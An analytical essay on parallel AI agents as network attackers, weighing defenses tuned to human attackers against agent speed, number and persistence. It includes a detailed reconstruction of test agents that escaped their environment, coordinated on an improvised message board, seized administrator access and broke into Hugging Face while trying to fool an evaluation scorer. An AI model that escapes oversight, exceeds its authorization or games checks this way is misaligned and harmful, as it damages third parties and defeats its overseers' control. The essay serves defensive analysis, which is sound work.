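# Parallel AI agents as attackers, and defenses built for human attackers

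## Defenses that assume a human attacker

An AI agent is an AI model that works toward a goal over many steps by using tools such as a command line or a browser. Some agents can break into computer networks, and one operator can run many of them at the same time, against one target or many, with or without contact between them. The press tends to call these parallel agents a swarm. To defend their networks, organizations cap failed logins, run software that raises an alert when activity looks unusual, and employ people to read the alerts. They chose many of the thresholds and response times with a human attacker in mind, who makes a limited number of attempts, works at a limited pace, falls into habits and needs sleep. Defenses tuned in this way are human-tempo controls, and researchers disagree about how much less protection they provide against a few hundred agents.

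### The course of an intrusion

Getting into a network is usually just the start of an attack. Catalogs of attacker behavior divide the rest differently. *Common cyber attacks* (2016), a white paper from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, lists four stages. ATT&CK, a public catalog from the US nonprofit MITRE, lists 15 attacker goals for company networks in its October edition, which also adds techniques involving AI, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026). The main steps in most intrusions are getting in, gaining privileges, moving between machines and reaching the goal.

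An intruder starts with one foothold, such as an employee's laptop, a stolen login or a server that faces the internet. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, lists targeted phishing emails and weaknesses in public web servers as typical routes. The defenses at this stage are firewalls, malware filters, patching (installing fixes for known software flaws) and password rules, including lockouts, which block an account after a set number of failed logins.

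An attacker who breaks into a machine usually gets only an ordinary user's rights, but needs an administrator's rights to encrypt a whole company's files for ransom. Attackers often get those rights by finding credentials left on the machine when an administrator logged in earlier, according to *Machine Speed is a lie*, a September 2026 essay by MalwareTech, the researcher who stopped the WannaCry worm in 2017. Defenders respond by giving each account only the rights it needs and by storing credentials where an intruder cannot read them.

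An intruder who has gained higher privileges uses them to enter other machines, a step known as lateral movement. Defenders limit it by dividing the network into segments, since most workstations don't need to connect to one another directly, and by giving every machine its own administrator password. The intruder's final goal may be to steal data, encrypt it or wreck systems. By then, the defender depends on noticing the intruder and cutting them off by isolating a machine or revoking credentials.

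A layered defense uses several defenses in sequence, so if an attack gets past one, another may still stop it. NCSC describes a case in which attackers used a known flaw in a large British company's website to infect more than 300 of the company's computers. Patching the flaw would have kept them out. Network monitoring caught them later, while they were still mapping the network and identifying important users, and the company then paid heavily to clean up.

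### What each control takes for granted

A rate limit caps how many requests or attempts a system accepts from one source, or for one account, in a given time. A lockout blocks the account for a while or until somebody resets it. NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, the US standards agency's rules for login systems, requires a system to disable a password or a code generator after at most 100 failed tries in a row on one account. NIST chose this limit by weighing the chance of a lucky guess against the trouble of restoring an account to its rightful owner. A six-digit code, for example, has a million possible values, so 100 guesses succeed one time in 10,000. For fingerprints and other biometrics, the basic rule combines a rate limit with a lockout, requiring a wait of at least 30 seconds before each new try after five failures and a full stop at 50.

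These numbers rely on human attackers making few attempts. A cap of 100 guesses works equally well whether the guesses arrive over an afternoon or within a second. But it does depend on the attacker having few other accounts to try, because a one in 10,000 chance per account would let an attacker into about ten of a hundred thousand accounts on average.

Some limits instead rely on legitimate users being slow. *Protecting Small Organizations from AI Bots with Logrip* (2025) proposes a filter that separates people from bots partly by the human sleep cycle and a daily number of requests that no person could reach. Such a filter presumably becomes somewhat less effective as legitimate users send their own agents.

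Anomaly detection raises an alert when activity departs from a baseline set by employees' normal routines. It also relies on intruders having recognizable routines. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), a team led from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, note that human operators settle into consistent ways of working, which defenders learn to profile. The team expects agents to vary their behavior more, but this is largely untested because, by its own account, almost nobody has studied what malicious agents look like on a network.

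The alerts go to people, often in a security operations center, where analysts try to find the real attacks among the false alarms. *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues, 2026) reports that six rules in one company's detection tool produced 15,060 alerts in a week, including those from a simulated attack. The company also ran other tools. Most alerts in such centers are false, and analysts who have to sort through them start to miss the real ones.

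To rank alerts, Uetz and colleagues tested five assumptions about those that point to an attack: they are severe, cluster in time, include several kinds, are of rare kinds, and come at irregular times. Averaged over eight datasets, a ranking that combined all five placed a true alert above a false one about 92% of the time, compared with 72% for severity alone. That shortens the queue, but people still have to work through it. According to MalwareTech, analysts triage the alert and declare an incident, others review it, and only then does anyone shut the intruder out. That last step often belongs to a different department, and the whole process can take days.

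A team like this depends on the attacker working slowly, because it has to finish before the intruder does. It also depends on the attacker having limited attention. Mittelsteadt and colleagues point out that a human group can manage only so many intrusions at once and must choose its targets carefully. Sophisticated attacks have therefore been rare enough for analysts to investigate them closely and put less effort into the many crude ones. Even so, MalwareTech complains that ordinary ransomware crews, working by hand, already outrun the chain easily.

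### Agents compared with worms and botnets

Automated attacks long predate AI agents. They include worms, which are malware that copies itself from machine to machine, and botnets, which are sets of hijacked machines under common control. In 1988, the Morris worm reached a tenth of the internet in under a day. In 2003, the number of machines infected with the SQL Slammer worm doubled every 8.5 seconds. MalwareTech uses this history to argue that language models are a slow form of automation, since the WannaCry worm could have infected hundreds of systems in the time a chatbot takes to answer a greeting.

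Worms and botnets lack variety. Every copy carries the same technique, or the same small set of techniques, so a defense that stops one copy stops them all. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology writes in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2026) that attacks of this kind on a single target typically all fail or all succeed. One patch or shared signature can end a campaign against everyone who applies it.

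An agent can examine a machine, choose an approach that suits it, and try another if that fails. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, built a worm that does this. It runs on an open-weight model that anyone can download and that is small enough for a single graphics processor. They released it 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 machines. On average, it gained elevated access on 23 of them and copied itself to 20. Three of the flaws it exploited became public only after the model's training had ended, and the worm found them in published advisories as it ran.

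Patching one vulnerability does not stop an attack like that. But the researchers had planted common vulnerabilities on the machines, so the experiment is better evidence that an agent-driven worm can adapt than of how far one would spread in a well-maintained network.

### What repeated attempts are worth

Variety matters because of some elementary probability. Suppose one attempt succeeds with probability *p*. It fails with probability 1 − *p*, and *k* attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, provided they are independent, meaning that the failure of one is little guide to the next. The chance of at least one success is then

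1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

A realistic value for *p* is 30%. In a UK AI Security Institute test from April 2026, which MalwareTech discusses, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview took over a simulated company network in 3 of 10 tries, with nobody defending it. At 30% each, two independent attempts succeed at least once 51% of the time (1 − 0.7²), and ten do so 97% of the time. If the attempts are identical, they all succeed or all fail for the same reason, so the chance of at least one success stays at 30% no matter how many there are.

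In AI evaluations, pass@k is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts at a task succeeds. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) compares it with the probability that all *k* succeed. A wide gap between the two suggests that an agent's success depends a good deal on luck, which an attacker can exploit by retrying.

Real agents fall somewhere between independent and identical. *CWE-bench* (2026) gave agents four tries at each of 250 software-repair tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded every time on 138 tasks, some of the time on 44, and never on 68, so its success rate on a single try was between 60% and 68%. According to the formula, four tries at that rate should solve at least 97% of the tasks, but they solved only 73%. The estimate is too high because it uses an average for *p*, but *p* is close to one on some tasks and close to zero on others, and more tries help very little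 on tasks the model cannot do.

Mixing models helped more. Claude Opus 5.5, Muse Wonder and Gemini 4 Argon each solved from 193 to 198 of the tasks, but together they solved 226.

Retries may help more in hacking exercises than in repair. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others for 45 of 79 tasks, and another did so for 39. But Guan and colleagues mention that small models sometimes retry an exploit that has already proved useless. An attacker who launches a thousand copies of one agent probably gets considerably fewer than a thousand independent attempts, and nobody has published a reliable way to estimate how many.

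### Speed, number and persistence

Official guidance often describes the threat in a single broad phrase. For instance, New Zealand's NCSC's *Opportunities for AI in Cyber Defence* (2026) describes attackers using AI to improve the "speed, scale and sophistication" of their work. The security industry's favorite phrase, "machine speed", is even vaguer. MalwareTech takes it to mean that the stages between the first foothold and the goal, which people still mostly carry out by hand, might become automatic.

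That phrase mixes up at least three quantities: how fast one attempt goes, how many attempts run at once, and how long they continue. In the simplest version of Lohn's count, the total number of attempts is the number of attackers times the time they have, divided by the time one attempt takes. One agent that needs an hour per attempt makes 24 attempts in a day. Twenty-four such agents make 24 attempts in an hour, as does one agent working 24 times as fast.

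The total is the same in each case, but the demands on the defenders differ. With the fast agent, they have two and a half minutes to interrupt each attempt. With the 24 agents, they have an hour for each attempt but must handle 24 investigations at once. With the lone slow agent, they have time to deal with each attempt as it comes, provided someone stays attentive through the night.

Attacks also can't be sped up as much as is often claimed. Lohn points out that network scans are already automated, that phishing emails don't work until someone opens them, and that the connection limits how fast files can be stolen. Defenders can slow an attack by requiring human approval for risky actions, throttling transfers or locking accounts. Attackers often hold back to avoid setting off alerts, and their maximum speed then matters less than their patience.

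Measurements are scarce. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) treats speed and scale as a "tempo property" of an attack rather than a step in it, and finds no common way to measure the tempo of attack and defense. Even the intrusion at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, where agents took many thousands of actions, has no human-paced baseline for comparison.

It is more useful to ask which controls weaken when each attempt gets faster, when more attempts run at once, or when the attempts keep coming than to ask whether existing defenses can cope with AI attackers. The broader question is too coarse for evidence like this because a lockout, an anomaly detector and a tired analyst may fail for different reasons, or not fail at all.

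## Three views of what parallel agents change

Three positions recur in the debate over agents as attackers. The first is that defenses built for human attackers are failing, so organizations must automate detection and response and share what they detect. The second is that fast automated attacks are decades old, and controls that never depended on speed still stop them. The third is that large numbers of agents are not very effective against a network with several good defenses in a row. These positions overlap more than the tone of the debate suggests, and a security chief could reasonably accept parts of all three.

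### The case for automated, shared defense

Mittelsteadt and colleagues make this case at greatest length, in a report from May 2026. They argue that defenders recognize attackers by what they repeat, and that agents need to repeat very little. They add that an attacker can divide a campaign among several AI companies, so that no company sees all of it, and can pursue more targets at once than defenders have analysts to investigate. If all of that is right, neither hiring more analysts nor improving the software inside a single company will help much.

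Many detection tools compare files, network addresses and commands with records of earlier attacks, so they catch an attack only if it closely resembles one already seen. Skilled malware authors have long changed their code to avoid a match, and the argument is that agents could make such changes routine. In 2025, Google documented PROMPTFLUX, a malware family designed to rewrite its own code every hour using Google's Gemini model.

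Anomaly detection needs no prior record of an attack, but Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect agents to keep many of their actions below its alert threshold. They also point out that companies now run their own agents for IT administration, with the same legitimate tools that an intruder's agent would use. The second problem seems more solid, because legitimate agents make normal activity harder to distinguish from an attack even if malicious agents turn out to be clumsy. The team also cites early research in which agents left recognizable traces in the tools they called and the traffic they produced.

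How much of a campaign an AI company can see depends on which models the attackers use and where they run them. In September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage operation against about thirty organizations. It had a good view because the attackers ran the operation through its Claude models. In a campaign against the Mexican government, attackers combined models from Anthropic and OpenAI. When attackers combine models this way, each company sees only some of the requests, and those may look harmless on their own. If attackers run an open-weight model on private hardware, no AI company sees the requests.

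Parallel agents could also attack more targets at once. Security operations centers already receive an average of 4,484 alerts a day and never review 67% of them, according to a study the team cites. Agents could add many sophisticated intrusions to that queue. Defenders also share warnings mostly within one industry or one country, while a single operator's agents could attack hospitals, banks and water utilities in several countries on the same day.

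The team wants AI systems to help sort alerts and researchers to set up honeypots (decoy systems that attract attackers) to learn how malicious agents behave. It also proposes digital identifiers for legitimate agents that deal with critical infrastructure. Malicious agents would usually have no identifier, so defenders could set known agents aside and look harder at the remaining traffic.

Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose an Agentic Cybersecurity Exchange, an industry-led body through which AI companies and cloud providers would pool signs of malicious agents. It would be modeled on the Global Signal Exchange, which Google launched in 2024 to fight scams. The Global Signal Exchange has grown from 40 million signals to more than 700 million, and about 60% of the signals that members shared were new to the recipients. This is decent evidence that companies have useful information that others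 lack. But an agent's behavior is probably harder to put into a shared database than a scammer's web address.

There is less evidence for automated triage. In one simulated exercise, a partly autonomous assistant cut the average response time from eight hours to 90 minutes and halved the number of alerts that people had to review. But the team acknowledges that independent evaluations in working security centers are scarce. A model may classify a real attack as harmless, or an attacker may manipulate it with planted text. The team therefore favors having analysts approve every important action at first and hand over routine decisions only once the system has proved reliable.

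*BlueSTAR* (2026), a design for autonomous network defense, makes the more specific proposal of automating the decisions analysts make between an alert and the response. Software already raises alerts around the clock and can carry out a response, but analysts still judge which alerts are real and choose what to do about them. *BlueSTAR* treats this division of labor as sound for attacks at human speed.

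Adkins, Evron and Schneier (2025) make an earlier and more dramatic version of the argument in *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, an essay that the trade publication CSO ran in October 2025. Heather Adkins is Google's security chief, and Bruce Schneier is a cryptographer and longtime security writer. They argue that agents can be useful without outdoing the best human hackers, as long as they excel in speed, scale, scope or sophistication.

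From there, Adkins and colleagues reason that agents will turn rare expertise into a commodity and give average criminals an outsized advantage. They also expect defenders to lose the time they used to have for patching once a flaw became public. They again propose automation as the answer, ending in networks that find and repair their own flaws. They open the essay by saying that AI hacking will change everything, but end by calling their scenarios for defense speculation and acknowledging that AI attacks may not develop as feared. The essay is therefore best read as a warning about where AI hacking is heading, and is less useful for judging how far it has progressed.

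### The case that prevention still works

Marcus Hutchins, known as MalwareTech, accepts that attacks are getting faster but rejects nearly everything the security industry infers from that. *AI malware* (Scholes, 2026) identifies him as principal threat researcher at the security company Expel, so he is criticizing the marketing of his own industry.

The best-documented case is SQL Slammer, also known as Sapphire. Moore, Paxson and colleagues reconstructed its course from traffic records in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003). The worm began to spread shortly before 05:30 UTC on January 25, 2003, and within ten minutes it had infected more than 90% of the vulnerable machines on the internet, at least 75,000 in all. Slammer took 8.5 seconds to double in number, compared with about 37 minutes for Code Red, a worm from 2001. Slammer was faster because it fitted into a single small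 packet and didn't have to wait for an answer from each machine it contacted, as Code Red did, so only the infected machine's connection limited how fast it could spread.

Many network operators were blocking the worm's traffic within an hour, which was quick by ordinary standards. Blocking eased the congestion but protected almost nobody, because the worm had already reached nearly every machine it could infect. Microsoft had released a patch about six months earlier.

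Both sides can cite this history. Slammer's speed made no difference on a patched machine, which is MalwareTech's point. But Moore and colleagues concluded that defenses against worms had to be automatic because no administrator could react in time, which is close to what Mittelsteadt and colleagues say about agents. And although a patch existed, at least 75,000 machines didn't have it.

Large numbers of attempts are not new either. By the time authorities took down the Emotet botnet in January 2021, it had infected 1.6 million systems, largely by sending malicious emails from its victims' accounts to people who knew them. MalwareTech estimates that an empty web server would receive hundreds of thousands of automated break-in attempts a day, some of them from WannaCry, which is still circulating. Most organizations survive this because the attempts are crude and repetitive.

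MalwareTech next argues that language models are a poor way to speed up attacks. The leading ones produce between 30 and 400 tokens, or fragments of words, per second, while ordinary code runs almost instantly. The usual route from a first foothold to control of a company's network also varies so little that a simple script could probably follow it. He believes ransomware crews haven't written that script because they already succeed often enough by hand. If he is right, attackers could have had, years ago, much of the speed that people now fear from AI.

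The comparison with worms has limits, however. Once an intruder is inside a network, the difference an agent makes depends on whether it is faster than a human operator, or lets one operator do the work of fifty. MalwareTech looked for reliable comparisons of how fast agents and people work and found none.

He also argues that criminals take the easiest route that works, which is usually to buy a service. Underground sellers offer malware, phishing, spam and access to company networks, mostly cheaper and better than what a criminal could build with AI. Most attackers have therefore not adopted AI, and attacks that AI carries out on its own remain extremely rare.

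Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, independently support this. They drew on a collection of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels, spanning more than 15 years. They found plenty of interest in AI but little disruption. Skilled criminals used it much as other programmers do, to check errors and look up code, while beginners got more out of ready-made scripts than out of AI. The clearest effects were in trades that were already highly automated, such as running social media bots and manipulating search results. AI companies' safeguards also seemed to be preventing some misuse.

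That is the best evidence on adoption here, but Hughes and colleagues excluded state hackers and serious organized crime, which have the money and skill to build something new. Their study also dates from March 2026, a month before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview.

Finally, MalwareTech argues that human-run security teams already lose to human attackers because organizations use monitoring as a substitute for securing the network. The average intruder moves on from the first machine in under half an hour, so an AI system that sorts alerts instantly is little help if the company then takes a day to shut the intruder out. Preventive controls don't depend on a fast response. If a machine stores no credentials that an intruder can read, it doesn't matter how quickly the intruder looks for them.

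MalwareTech concedes that if attackers adopted sophisticated AI tools at scale, "all bets are going to be off" for security teams that rely on AI in place of human analysts. He thinks the defending agent has the harder job because it has to read far more data, avoid false alarms and keep services running, while the attacking agent mainly needs to check whether its last step worked.

This weakens the case for automated defense more than it weakens his own, since he never counted on those teams. But it leaves him relying on prevention alone, and he himself complains that executives put off hardening their networks because it is slow, expensive and disruptive.

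flyingpenguin's *Fighting AI Speed is Like Trying to Outswim Loch Ness Monster*, a blog post written in reply to MalwareTech, endorses the preventive controls he recommends but disputes his evidence. MalwareTech accepts a security vendor's figures on how fast intruders move, but dismisses the figure in the same report for the growth of AI-enabled attacks. The post also cites a case he omits, in which an amateur used commercially available AI models to break into at least fourteen companies. MalwareTech's claim that AI-enabled attacks are rare is an expert's impression, based on a private view of criminal operations that outsiders cannot check. flyingpenguin is right that vendors' claims to the contrary are no easier to verify.

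Another part of the argument is out of date. MalwareTech stressed that Mythos Preview failed in seven of ten tries on an undefended network. In *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on December 1, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a harder test, on a simulated company network that had been through a security review and had no deliberately planted way in. According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. The institute had switched off the model's safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model some extra access at the start. Even so, it is no longer plausible to argue that the best models fail too often to be dangerous, though these results don't show whether criminals are using them.

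### The case for layers

Lohn starts by granting much of what the other two camps dispute. He assumes that AI does produce huge numbers of attempts and that they really differ from one another. According to his models, a target then needs surprisingly little additional defense, provided that each attempt has to get past every layer.

This is because the chances of getting past each layer multiply. If each defense fails half the time, every extra one doubles the number of attempts an attacker can expect to need. Ten such defenses let through about one attempt in a thousand, and twenty about one in a million. The attacker's effort therefore has to grow exponentially as the defender adds layers one at a time, even if the agents are faster.

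This result depends on getting past one defense not helping with the next, but a stolen administrator password could defeat several at once. There also have to be enough defenses, and Lohn mentions that an exposed web service may have only one or two. Each additional defense may slow systems down or annoy users.

An agent's ability to learn from failure matters most. In the extreme case, an agent fails once against each defense and beats it every time after that. It then needs about twenty attempts to get through ten defenses, instead of a thousand. The layers no longer keep the attacker out, but they delay it, and each attempt gives the defender another chance to notice. Lohn finds that layers can still hold against very large numbers of such attackers if the defender has a reasonable chance of detecting each attempt.

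Detection also has to lead to repairs. Lohn assumes that once defenders discover an attack, their logs show which defenses the attacker broke, and they repair all of them. But MalwareTech describes companies that wipe the infected machine and leave the stolen credentials active, because changing them might interrupt somebody's work. The intruder can then return with a working password and use what he learned. Lohn's assumption of full repair seems the most likely to fail in practice, and extra layers of defense don't make up for that if the same password opens most of them.

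Lohn presents the models as a starting point for thinking about scale and doesn't judge whether AI favors attackers overall. The models support the limited claim that attack volume shouldn't worry a well-defended organization much unless it is combined with learning and weak detection.

### Where they agree, and where they part

All of these writers recommend the same basic hardening, in more than one layer. MalwareTech's advice is to "do the basics" first. Mittelsteadt and colleagues treat hardening as one of four tasks, alongside slowing the spread of dangerous models, detecting malicious agents and disrupting them. They cite Lohn's models as a reason to invest in detection.

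Even the more alarmed guidance relies on conventional defenses. The Cloud Security Alliance's *The "AI Vulnerability Storm"* (2026), a briefing for security chiefs, urges them to use AI agents in every part of their work and to rehearse for several severe incidents in the same week. It also tells them to divide up their networks, filter outgoing traffic and require more than a password to log in, and it concedes that most AI-based defenses are still immature. Six months after his essay with Adkins and Evron, Schneier and Barath Raghavan published the calmer *What Anthropic’s Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), which describes Mythos as a real but incremental step. They recommend giving each component only the access it needs, an old idea they consider as relevant as ever.

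Automation itself is not in dispute. MalwareTech wants certain alerts, such as an attempt to steal stored credentials, to disconnect the machine and lock the account immediately, without waiting for an analyst or a language model. The disagreement is over ambiguous alerts, which need judgment, and what to pay for first. Mittelsteadt and colleagues would make detection a strategic priority, while MalwareTech suspects that buying AI monitoring mainly gives executives another reason to postpone hardening.

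Beyond that, they differ on seven points:

- How common agent-run attacks are. MalwareTech calls them extremely rare. Mittelsteadt and colleagues think agents will probably account for nearly all cyber threats in the near future, but admit that policymakers have almost no data. A shortage of known cases is hard to interpret, because it could mean that attackers seldom use agents or that defenders seldom recognize them.
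- What attempts cost. Mass campaigns make sense only if models are cheap to run and succeed reasonably often. Mittelsteadt and colleagues think the early evidence points that way, whereas MalwareTech reckoned that criminals could hire people for the same money.
- Whether attempts are independent. Copies of one agent may share its blind spots, which makes them worth less than Lohn's models assume, while copies that learn from each other are worth more. He leaves out sharing among attackers because rivals would be wary of it, but agents that work for the same operator have no reason to be.
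- Whether caps bind. Lohn counts them among the defender's advantages, but they restrain an operator with many agents only if whatever the cap counts, such as accounts or network addresses, is in short supply.
- Whether volume exposes the attacker. In Lohn's models, every attempt is another chance of detection. Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect agents to make each attempt harder to recognize, and to scatter the attempts across organizations that don't compare notes.
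- Whether defenders can act in time. Mittelsteadt and colleagues hope that AI can speed up triage and eventually the response itself. MalwareTech doubts that this would be enough and would rather avoid the race. In Lohn's models, a small loss of speed relative to the attacker sharply cuts the number of attempts that a given set of layers can withstand, though extra layers can make up for it.
- Who gains from automated bug-finding. Adkins and colleagues fear that it will tip the balance toward attackers, and the Cloud Security Alliance expects the burden of patching to overwhelm many defenders in the near term. Raghavan and Schneier think defenders will probably come out ahead eventually, at least for phones, browsers and other software that is easy to update, after what may be a few years of constant hacks. MalwareTech considers newly discovered flaws a distraction, because an intruder who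 uses one still has to cross a network that the defender controls.

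## What documented campaigns show

Since July 2026, there has been a well-documented intrusion by hundreds of agents working in parallel. Agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, though nobody had told them to. In the other campaigns with a detailed public record, people chose the targets and had AI do much of the work. There is much less evidence that criminals or governments use agents on anything like the scale of the Hugging Face intrusion.

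### How a test became an attack

OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability with ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks. In each task, an agent must break into a program through one specified vulnerability and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. No model has ever solved 198 of the tasks, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, and some are probably impossible. To see the models' full abilities, OpenAI ran them without the filters that block dangerous cyber work in its products. It also let some agents reason at far greater length than its products allow.

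The most detailed account of the agents' behavior is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. They spent six days at OpenAI working from about 1,300 agent transcripts, many of them very long. They left most of the reading to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They warn that these agents made mistakes and may have exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the attackers were. The report's counts are probably more reliable than its anecdotes.

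Starting on the evening of July 7, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. But they all fetched software from the same internal server, and some noticed traces of one another there. Late on July 8, an agent with an impossible task used the server to post a request for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had used this improvised message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

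At most about 6% of the agents found the board, and these were disproportionately agents that couldn't succeed honestly and looked for other ways to pass. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed there came from the unsolved group, which makes up only 22% of the benchmark.

Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they concluded that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI ran no such check. The agents were interested in Hugging Face mainly because it might hold records of other ExploitGym runs, which could show how the scorer worked.

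An earlier message board had appeared in May, when agents in training began leaving one another notes on the same kind of server. In early July, their heavy traffic knocked the server out, and OpenAI discovered that agents had gained administrator rights on it. The company replaced it with a fresh copy, which erased the old messages. Agents were leaving messages again within about 20 hours of the tests resuming. OpenAI notes that it had trained the main model while the earlier board existed, so replacing the server did not remove what the model had learned.

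### Five days in July

Hugging Face later reconstructed the attack from the agents' logs. Its summary, reprinted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), covers about 17,600 actions, grouped into about 6,280 clusters. They run from 02:28 UTC on July 9 to 14:14 UTC on July 13.

*Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, an analysis by the IT company noze, gives a breakdown by day. The daily figures add up to 17,613, the same total as in Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, an interactive replay of the attack that also describes a spike on the third day.

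| Date (UTC) | Recovered actions | Actions per minute | Main events |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 9, from 02:28 | 3,779 | 2.9 | Agents take over a third party's sandbox and use it as a base |
| July 10 | 1,135 | 0.8 | Agents look for a way in, and one finds exposed credentials |
| July 11 | 7,677 | 5.3 | Agents read files on Hugging Face's servers, then run their own code there |
| July 12 | 3,892 | 2.7 | Many agents stop at about 01:30; the rest explore the internal network and source code |
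| July 13, until 14:14 | 1,130 | 1.3 | Agents copy out data, and Hugging Face shuts them out |

The break-in began on Saturday, July 11. At about 04:40, one agent found a flaw that exposed files on a Hugging Face server. At about 16:00, another ran its own code on one of the machines that process datasets. By 19:53, according to noze, agents had full control of a server, and by 22:43 they held a credential that gave them administrator rights over several clusters of servers. OpenAI says its agents ran code on 41 dataset-processing workers, and that they went from the first worker to high-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours.

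The damage was small for such a deep intrusion, more because of what the agents were looking for than because of limits on what they could reach. They downloaded four private code repositories. The only customer content they accessed was five datasets, which seem to hold challenges and solutions from ExploitGym and a related benchmark. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models or datasets.

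### How fast the agents were

The recovered actions span just under 108 hours and average about 2.7 a minute. Three people each typing one command a minute could keep up, as long as others relieved them at night. On July 11, when 44% of the actions took place, it would have taken five or six people. A human team could therefore have matched the overall pace, although OpenAI, Hugging Face and noze all describe the attack in terms of machine speed.

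The true rate was higher. Hugging Face recovered the actions from logs on one outside machine that the agents used as a base, so the count probably misses some actions they took by other routes. The agents also sent one another nearly ten messages and files a minute on average, many about other projects. Still, the recovered actions average only about 25 for each of the 700 agents that took part. Even if the real total were several times larger, no single agent would have needed to work especially fast on Hugging Face.

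The agents also didn't move quickly once they were inside. Breakout time is how long an attacker takes to get from a first foothold to another machine or to higher privileges. MalwareTech cites an average of under half an hour for intruders in general. Going by the timestamps above, the agents took nearly four hours to get from running code on one worker to full control of a server, or about 15 hours counting from the first exposed files.

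The comparison is a bit unfair to the agents, because criminal crews follow a familiar route through company networks and these agents had to work out an unfamiliar one. The timestamps are also partly reconstructed. Still, the comparison supports MalwareTech's view that language models are not a very fast way to attack. Slammer reached nearly all its victims within ten minutes, while the agents needed about 11 hours just to get from their first useful flaw to running code.

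The number of attempts seems to have mattered more. Fortune (2026) reports that, according to Hugging Face's public timeline, most of the actions failed. If each cluster of actions was roughly one attempt, the agents made about one attempt a minute for four and a half days, and nearly all of them failed. A human crew would probably have given up much earlier and picked an easier target.

Only a few agents made the decisive discoveries. One agent found the exposed credentials on July 10 and, the next morning, the flaw that exposed server files. A different agent was the first to run code. This is consistent with how repeated attempts work, since many failures matter little to the attacker if one attempt succeeds. It doesn't show that 700 agents were necessary. Nobody has rerun the attack with fewer agents, and a few dozen might have found the same flaws with some luck.

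Persistence is harder to measure, but the attack didn't depend on any particular agent. At about 01:30 on July 12, many agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at once. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process ended their runs. The remaining agents still had the shared notes and credentials, and Hugging Face recovered nearly 3,900 actions from that day.

Something similar happened on OpenAI's own systems a week later, on July 19. Agents running a different internal model came across key material that earlier agents had left on the software server and used it to regain administrator access. Stopping every running agent therefore may not end a campaign, because a new agent can continue the work using what the old ones left behind.

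### How one discovery spread

The formula for repeated attempts assumes that the attempts are independent, but at Hugging Face, agents read one another's results and acted on them.

After the discovery at 04:40 on July 11, a second agent reproduced the result and posted it on the board. At that point, about 20% of the active agents were taking part in the attack, many of them just trying to open accounts or get access to private datasets. The share started to climb steeply around 06:00, and around noon hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board in this period took part.

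None of these agents had to discover the flaw again. This differs greatly from Lohn's models, which leave out sharing among attackers. A defense that stops 999 of 1,000 agents is of little use once the successful agent has published its method to the others. Hugging Face described the change as "a step increase in the number of paths an attacker can test", and added that attackers can replace failed paths faster.

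Sharing also has a disadvantage for the attacker, though, because it reduces variety. By the afternoon of July 11, about 60% of the board's messages and files concerned Hugging Face, and hundreds of agents were relying on the same few flaws and credentials. When Hugging Face revoked credentials on July 13, several agents found that their access no longer worked, and one told the others that a shared token had stopped working. A defender who knows which stolen credential a thousand agents all depend on can lock them out about as easily as a single agent.

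The agents also divided up the work. A few acted as coordinators and assigned others to different parts of Hugging Face's systems. One agent sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active, mostly for projects to fool the scorer. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, nine had received work that traced back to that agent. Some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks, because the results would help the rest.

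Wijk and colleagues believe the group achieved things that a single agent could not have, even if it ran for a very long time. But the agents were unevenly organized. They duplicated work, got into conflicts, and eventually began signing their messages because some had impersonated others.

Other models might not cooperate so readily. OpenAI had trained its internal model for persistence and for work with other agents, and later found that training had sometimes rewarded improvised cooperation. But an attacker who wanted agents to share their findings could set them up to do so. These agents had to build their own means of communication on a server intended for something else, which suggests that a group designed to share findings would work much better.

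### The weaknesses they used

The agents got in through new vulnerabilities and then spread because of ordinary mistakes. They left OpenAI's test environment through a previously unknown flaw in the software server, which patching could not have prevented because no patch existed. They entered Hugging Face through flaws in how it processed uploaded datasets.

Much of the rest depended on badly protected credentials. On July 10, an agent found working credentials of Hugging Face users openly available on the internet. OpenAI puts the number at 14, while Wijk and colleagues mention two. Once inside, agents found a key for the company's private network on a machine they had compromised, and a signing key that let them issue themselves valid login tokens.

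The worst mistake was a shared service account misconfigured with administrator rights over several clusters. According to noze, that one line of configuration, written years earlier, was more useful to the attackers at that moment than all the new vulnerabilities combined.

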